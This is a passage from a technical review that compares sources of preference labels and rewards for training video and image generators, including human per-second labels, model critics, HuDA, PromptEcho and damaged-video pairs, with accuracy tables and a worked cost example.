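DenseDPO used a third as many labelled videos but saved little or no annotation time, because labelling 10,000 pairs second by second took about as long as giving 30,000 pairs one label each. It did require generating fewer videos, and it wasted fewer of them. Only about 10,000 of the 30,000 pairs given a single label had a clear winner, while more than 80% of the pairs labelled second by second had a clear winner in at least one second.

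### How well models label the same videos

Wu and colleagues also tested how well models predict these human labels, excluding ties. VideoReward was 71.9% accurate on one-second clips but 59.7% accurate on whole five-second videos, and VisionReward scored 72.5% and 62.1%. These pairs are much harder than those in VideoReward's own benchmark, because one generator made both videos in each pair from the same clip.

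GPT o3, an OpenAI model with no special training for this task, was right on 53.5% of whole videos. Having it judge each second separately and taking the majority verdict raised this to 70.6%. Showing it each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as a tie also raised accuracy on the short clips by around 10%.

They then trained the generator on each set of labels and scored the results with VisionReward:

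| Labels | Pairs | Text alignment | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| VisionReward, whole video | 55,000 | 0.785 | 0.347 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| People, whole video | 30,000 | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT o3, per second | 55,000 | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |
| People, per second | 10,000 | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

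GPT o3's labels did nearly as well as human labels, but with 5.5 times as many videos. Without a run on equal numbers, we can't tell how much the gap would widen. Human labels had a clearer advantage in the whole-video comparison. VisionReward labelled nearly twice as many pairs and was also used to score the results, yet human labels led to better scores on everything except visual quality, where the difference was tiny.

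Another experiment suggests why the critics' labels did worse. Wu and colleagues reversed some of their human labels and retrained the generator. With all labels correct, visual quality was 0.376. Reversing 20% of them lowered it only to 0.368, while reversing 40% lowered it to 0.250. Using half as many correct labels gave 0.305, and twice as many gave 0.395. A labeller that is wrong 20% of the time may therefore be good enough, but VideoReward and VisionReward were wrong on about 40% of the whole videos. Their errors probably also do more harm than random ones, because they tend to favour the same kinds of video.

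Critics learn some of those errors from people, so using a critic in place of people doesn't remove them. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 generated videos and made a still version of each by repeating a single frame. VisionReward scored the still version higher about 70% of the time, while VideoReward did so less than 21% of the time. The researchers point out that VisionReward's weights are fitted to people's overall choices, which favour still videos, while VideoReward averages separate scores. However, VideoReward's motion score alone was often higher for stiller versions of edited videos.

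In *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Karthik, Coskun and colleagues had several reward models rank images from several generators, then trained Stable Diffusion XL on the rankings with RankDPO, a version of DPO that uses the whole ranking. The trained generator followed prompts better on standard tests than one trained with DPO on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic. This doesn't show that the reward models' labels were better than people's, because the ranked images came partly from newer generators and the loss was also different. Some of the reward models had also learned from human choices, so the method mostly reuses human labels instead of replacing them.

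### A critic trained on constructed pairs

VideoPrefer showed that a critic trained on GPT-4V's labels can predict human choices about as well as one trained on human labels. Li and colleagues later trained a critic without asking people or a model for preferences. They used the eight edits from IsoVRBench to make 20,000 training pairs per edit and always labeled the original video as the winner.

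The critic, IsoVRM-Q2, has the same backbone and design as VideoReward. A second critic, IsoVRM-VR, starts from VideoReward's trained weights and trains on the same constructed pairs, so it has learned from both kinds of label. Li and colleagues used each of the three critics to train Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an open video generator, with GRPO. Raters compared the three generators on 80 prompts and repeated every comparison three times.

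| Critic | Training pairs | Accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench | Accuracy on VBench-2.0's human labels | Its generator's share of human comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 182,000 human | 73.2% | 56.3% | 43.3% |
| IsoVRM-Q2 | 160,000 constructed | 71.5% | 60.1% | 55.4% |
| IsoVRM-VR | Both | 73.3% | 63.5% | 51.2% |

IsoVRM-Q2 is less accurate than VideoReward on VideoGen-RewardBench, but it was used to train the generator that people liked most. One possible reason is that a critic can do well on the benchmark by recognising the generators, which doesn't help in GRPO, where all the videos come from the same generator. Five of the eight edits use the same generator for both videos, so IsoVRM-Q2 was trained on many such pairs. Those five edits also account for most of its accuracy on human labels. With those five alone, it still scored 69.6% on VideoGen-RewardBench.

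Another likely reason is the choice of training videos rather than who labeled them. In two of the eight edits, the losing video comes from Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, which the critic later helped to train, and the winner comes from a larger generator in the same family. These edits gave IsoVRM-Q2 40,000 training pairs that show how Wan2.2-TI2V-5B falls short of a better generator, while VideoReward's labels cover older generators and no version of Wan. A fairer test would have people label pairs from the same Wan generators.

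The human result is also less decisive than it looks from the 55.4% and 43.3% figures, because they include comparisons with the third generator. IsoVRM-Q2's generator beat VideoReward's in 135 of their 240 direct comparisons, or 56.2%. The standard error is at least 3.2 points, and probably more because these comparisons cover only 80 prompts. Raters gave the same verdict on a repeated comparison 63.3% of the time.

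Adding human labels didn't clearly make the generator worse, either. IsoVRM-VR's generator won 57.1% of its comparisons with VideoReward's generator, slightly more than IsoVRM-Q2's did. Its overall share of wins is lower only because it lost to IsoVRM-Q2's generator by 109 to 131, a gap that chance could easily explain. If the gap is real, IsoVRM-VR may have kept some of VideoReward's tendencies from judging older generators, since it started from VideoReward's weights. Alternatively, the human labels may have had little influence by the end of training. After training on the constructed pairs, the two critics' average accuracy on new examples of the eight edits differed by only 0.4 points.

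On the automatic benchmark VBench-2.0, the generator scored 47.3 before training, 49.0 after training with VideoReward, 49.8 with IsoVRM-Q2 and 51.5 with IsoVRM-VR. But the VideoReward generator would be ahead of the IsoVRM-Q2 generator without one of the 18 measures, consistency between camera views, on which they scored 33.4 and 70.3 respectively.

Making a critic better at a task also doesn't always improve the generator trained with it. IsoVRM-Q2 picks the correctly ordered video over the shuffled one 84.9% of the time, compared with 60.8% for VideoReward. But training with IsoVRM-Q2 lowered the generator's score for showing events in the right order from 19.9 to 17.7. The generator probably never shuffled whole segments, so the critic had little to correct.

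### What more human votes are worth

The Arena results are the best evidence for collecting more human labels. When Ban and colleagues increased the number of votes used to train their critic from 10,000 to about 5.6 million, the win rate of the generator trained with that critic, as judged by Gemini, rose from 53.7% to 64.2%. Most of the gain came within the first 100,000 votes.

Each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even the 3.1 points gained between 500,000 and 5.6 million votes are uncertain. For a team that pays for every label, the first 100,000 look like much better value than the next five million, but Arena's visitors vote for free.

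A critic's results can also improve without more votes. The 500,000-vote version of the Arena critic gave a win rate of 61.1%, compared with 58.1% for PickScore, which learned from roughly as many examples. The Arena critic has a far larger backbone and learned from newer votes.

The generator's training prompts also matter, and they need no preference labels. Ban and colleagues got results 3.6 points worse with 100,000 unfiltered prompts from Arena than with 10,000 carefully filtered ones. With PickScore as the critic, reducing the filtered set to 1,000 prompts lowered the win rate by only 1.5 points. Filtering the prompts may therefore be a better first step than buying another large batch of labels.

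### A human detector as the reward

For some faults, an existing model already gives a useful signal. *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (Ashutosh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HuDA, a reward for videos of people in motion. HuDA starts with an ordinary object detector's confidence that a frame contains a person. This confidence tends to fall when a body has an extra leg or an impossible pose, even though the detector was never trained on generated videos.

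HuDA adds up the detector's confidence over every run of six frames and keeps the lowest total, so one bad moment counts against the whole video. If the detector gives 0.98 in all six frames, the total is 5.88. If a distorted body lowers three of them to 0.60, the total is 4.74.

This score alone is easy to exploit. A backflip video can score well by showing only the take-off, with a perfectly drawn person who never leaves the ground. HuDA therefore has a language model describe five phases of the action, compares each description with a frame from the matching part of the video, and adds the similarity to the score with a weight of 0.5.

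Ashutosh and colleagues tested HuDA on pairs of videos where at least four of five annotators agreed on which showed the better human appearance. HuDA matched the majority's choice 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a detector trained on labelled examples of malformed people. A combination of visual and motion scores from DanceGRPO matched it only 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance, so general critics can apparently be almost useless for judging a specific fault.

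The researchers then used HuDA to train two sizes of Wan 2.1 with GRPO. Annotators preferred the people in the trained generators' videos to those from the comparison models in 73% of cases for hard actions such as backflips, 65% for medium ones and 63% for easy ones. When annotators judged how well the videos followed the prompt, their preferences stayed within four percentage points of an even split with the original Wan 2.1. Videos of animals also seemed to improve, although the evidence is a set of examples. HuDA doesn't assess lighting, style or anything else outside the action, so it suits a team that already knows its generator has trouble with bodies.

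### The prompt as its own answer

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, use a frozen VLM to reward images that follow the prompt. They give the VLM an image and the instruction "Describe this image in detail." Then, instead of letting it write an answer, they calculate how probable it finds the original prompt as the answer:

reward = average of log(probability of each token in the prompt)

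Suppose a prompt has three tokens. For an image that shows everything in the prompt, the VLM gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so the reward is −0.34. For an image with the wrong colour, the probability of the colour word drops from 0.8 to 0.2, which lowers the reward to −0.80. Each reward takes one pass through the VLM, and the rewards are fine-grained enough that two images rarely tie.

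With Qwen3-VL-32B as the VLM, the researchers trained two image generators, Z-Image and QwenImage-2512. Gemini judged which images followed 2,000 long prompts better:

| Generator | Reward | Trained version wins | Original wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | PromptEcho | 61.5% | 34.7% | 3.8% |
| Z-Image | PromptEcho with an 8-billion-parameter VLM | 57.6% | 39.3% | 3.2% |
| Z-Image | A score written by the 32-billion-parameter VLM | 28.0% | 31.3% | 40.8% |
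| QwenImage-2512 | PromptEcho | 53.3% | 37.0% | 9.7% |

The third row shows that the signal's usefulness depends heavily on how researchers extract it. The VLM is the same as in the first row, but when it wrote a score, it often gave every image for a prompt the same score, so GRPO-style training had no reward differences to learn from.

The gains also carried over to different prompts. On GenEval, Z-Image rose from 0.75 to 0.82 and QwenImage-2512 from 0.74 to 0.79. In a separate test on shopping posters, a version of the reward in which the VLM reads the text raised the share of images with every character correct from 68% to 75%.

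No people judged these images, and Gemini was instructed to ignore how they looked. This is a serious gap, because Ban and colleagues found that rewarding only faithfulness to the prompt washed out detail and made images worse overall. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that PromptEcho may not help with fine points of photographic taste. It makes more sense as an addition to a preference critic than as a replacement.

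### Real videos against damaged ones

DPO can also use pairs that need no generated videos. In *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a real video as the winner and a damaged copy as the loser. They make the copy by reversing the video, shuffling some of its frames, blurring it, shifting its colours or adding noise. The loss combines DPO with ordinary training on the real video, which helps keep the generator from drifting.

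Thirty people rated the results from 1 to 5. CogVideoX-2B averaged 3.12 before training, 3.27 after ordinary training on real videos, and 3.82 after training on both real videos and damaged copies. Most of the improvement was in the motion score, which rose from 2.32 to 2.92 and then to 3.93. The type of damage seems to matter. In the paper's examples, damaging only the frame order gave smoother but blurrier videos, and damaging only the images gave sharper videos with errors in leg movement.

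Cheng and colleagues didn't compare their method with DPO on human labels. The closest evidence comes from Du and colleagues' Reg-DPO, where people preferred the results of training on real-versus-generated pairs to those of training on human-labelled pairs. Generated losers should be a better choice than reversed videos when a team has the resources to produce them. They contain the mistakes a generator actually makes, while a reversed video may teach it to avoid something it never did.

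### A worked cost example

Suppose a team wants 30,000 pairs of videos for one round of DPO, and assume the following:

- Each video takes 550 seconds on one GPU, the figure Cheng and colleagues give for a 720p video from CogVideoX on an H100.
- A GPU costs $2 an hour.
- Two annotators and a reviewer each spend one minute on a pair, at $20 an hour, so a pair costs $1 to label.
- An existing critic takes two seconds to score a video, and people check 500 of its labels.

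| Labels | Pairs | Generating videos | Labelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30,000 | $18,300 | $30,000 | $48,300 |
| Existing critic | 30,000 | $18,300 | $600 | $18,900 |
| Existing critic | 165,000 | $100,800 | $900 | $101,700 |

With equal numbers of pairs, using the critic costs about 60% less than using human labellers. The last row shows the cost if model labels need 5.5 times as many videos to match human ones, as in the DenseDPO comparison. In that case, using the critic costs more than twice as much as using human labellers, because generating the extra videos costs far more than labelling them. Under these assumptions, the critic saves money only if it needs fewer than about 2.6 times as many pairs.

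For still images, by contrast, extra pairs add little to the total cost. If an image takes five seconds to generate, 330,000 images cost about $920, and the critic is cheaper even with 5.5 times as many pairs. Shorter or smaller videos fall in between.

A new critic costs more up front, because paying people to label 100,000 pairs costs $100,000 before counting the videos. Each later round saves about $29,400 compared with human labels, so the critic can't pay for itself before the fourth round. In reinforcement learning, a critic is worth having even if its labels save no money, because 300 rounds of 384 videos would otherwise mean stopping 300 times to wait for people's verdicts.

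Real-versus-damaged pairs require neither generation nor labelling, although someone still has to find suitable footage. HuDA and PromptEcho remove the need for labelling but still require generating outputs and training on them. PromptEcho's run on Z-Image, for example, took about 100 hours on 32 GPUs.

### Which source to use

Many teams will need more than one of these. The choices below are for teams that have already compared the labels with human judgement on a sample of the generator's outputs.

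| Situation | Source of labels or reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One round of DPO on videos that are expensive to generate | People, one second at a time | Accurate labels make the most of each video |
| DPO on still images | An existing critic, or several | Extra pairs cost little to generate |
| Reinforcement learning, or many rounds of DPO | A critic trained on human labels, including labels for the generator's own outputs | People can't keep up with the new outputs |
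| Visible faults in video and no money for annotators | A VLM, judging one second at a time in both orders | It was far more accurate on short clips than on whole videos |
| A known fault that researchers can create on purpose | Constructed pairs, added to the critic's training | The label is known in advance |
| Plenty of good footage and little compute | Real videos against damaged copies | No videos to generate before training |
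| Distorted people in action scenes | HuDA | General critics can miss these faults |
| Missing details from long image prompts | PromptEcho, with a preference critic for appearance | It rewards content but may miss poor looks |
| Deciding whether the generator has improved | People who see the outputs blind | A critic can't reveal its own mistakes |
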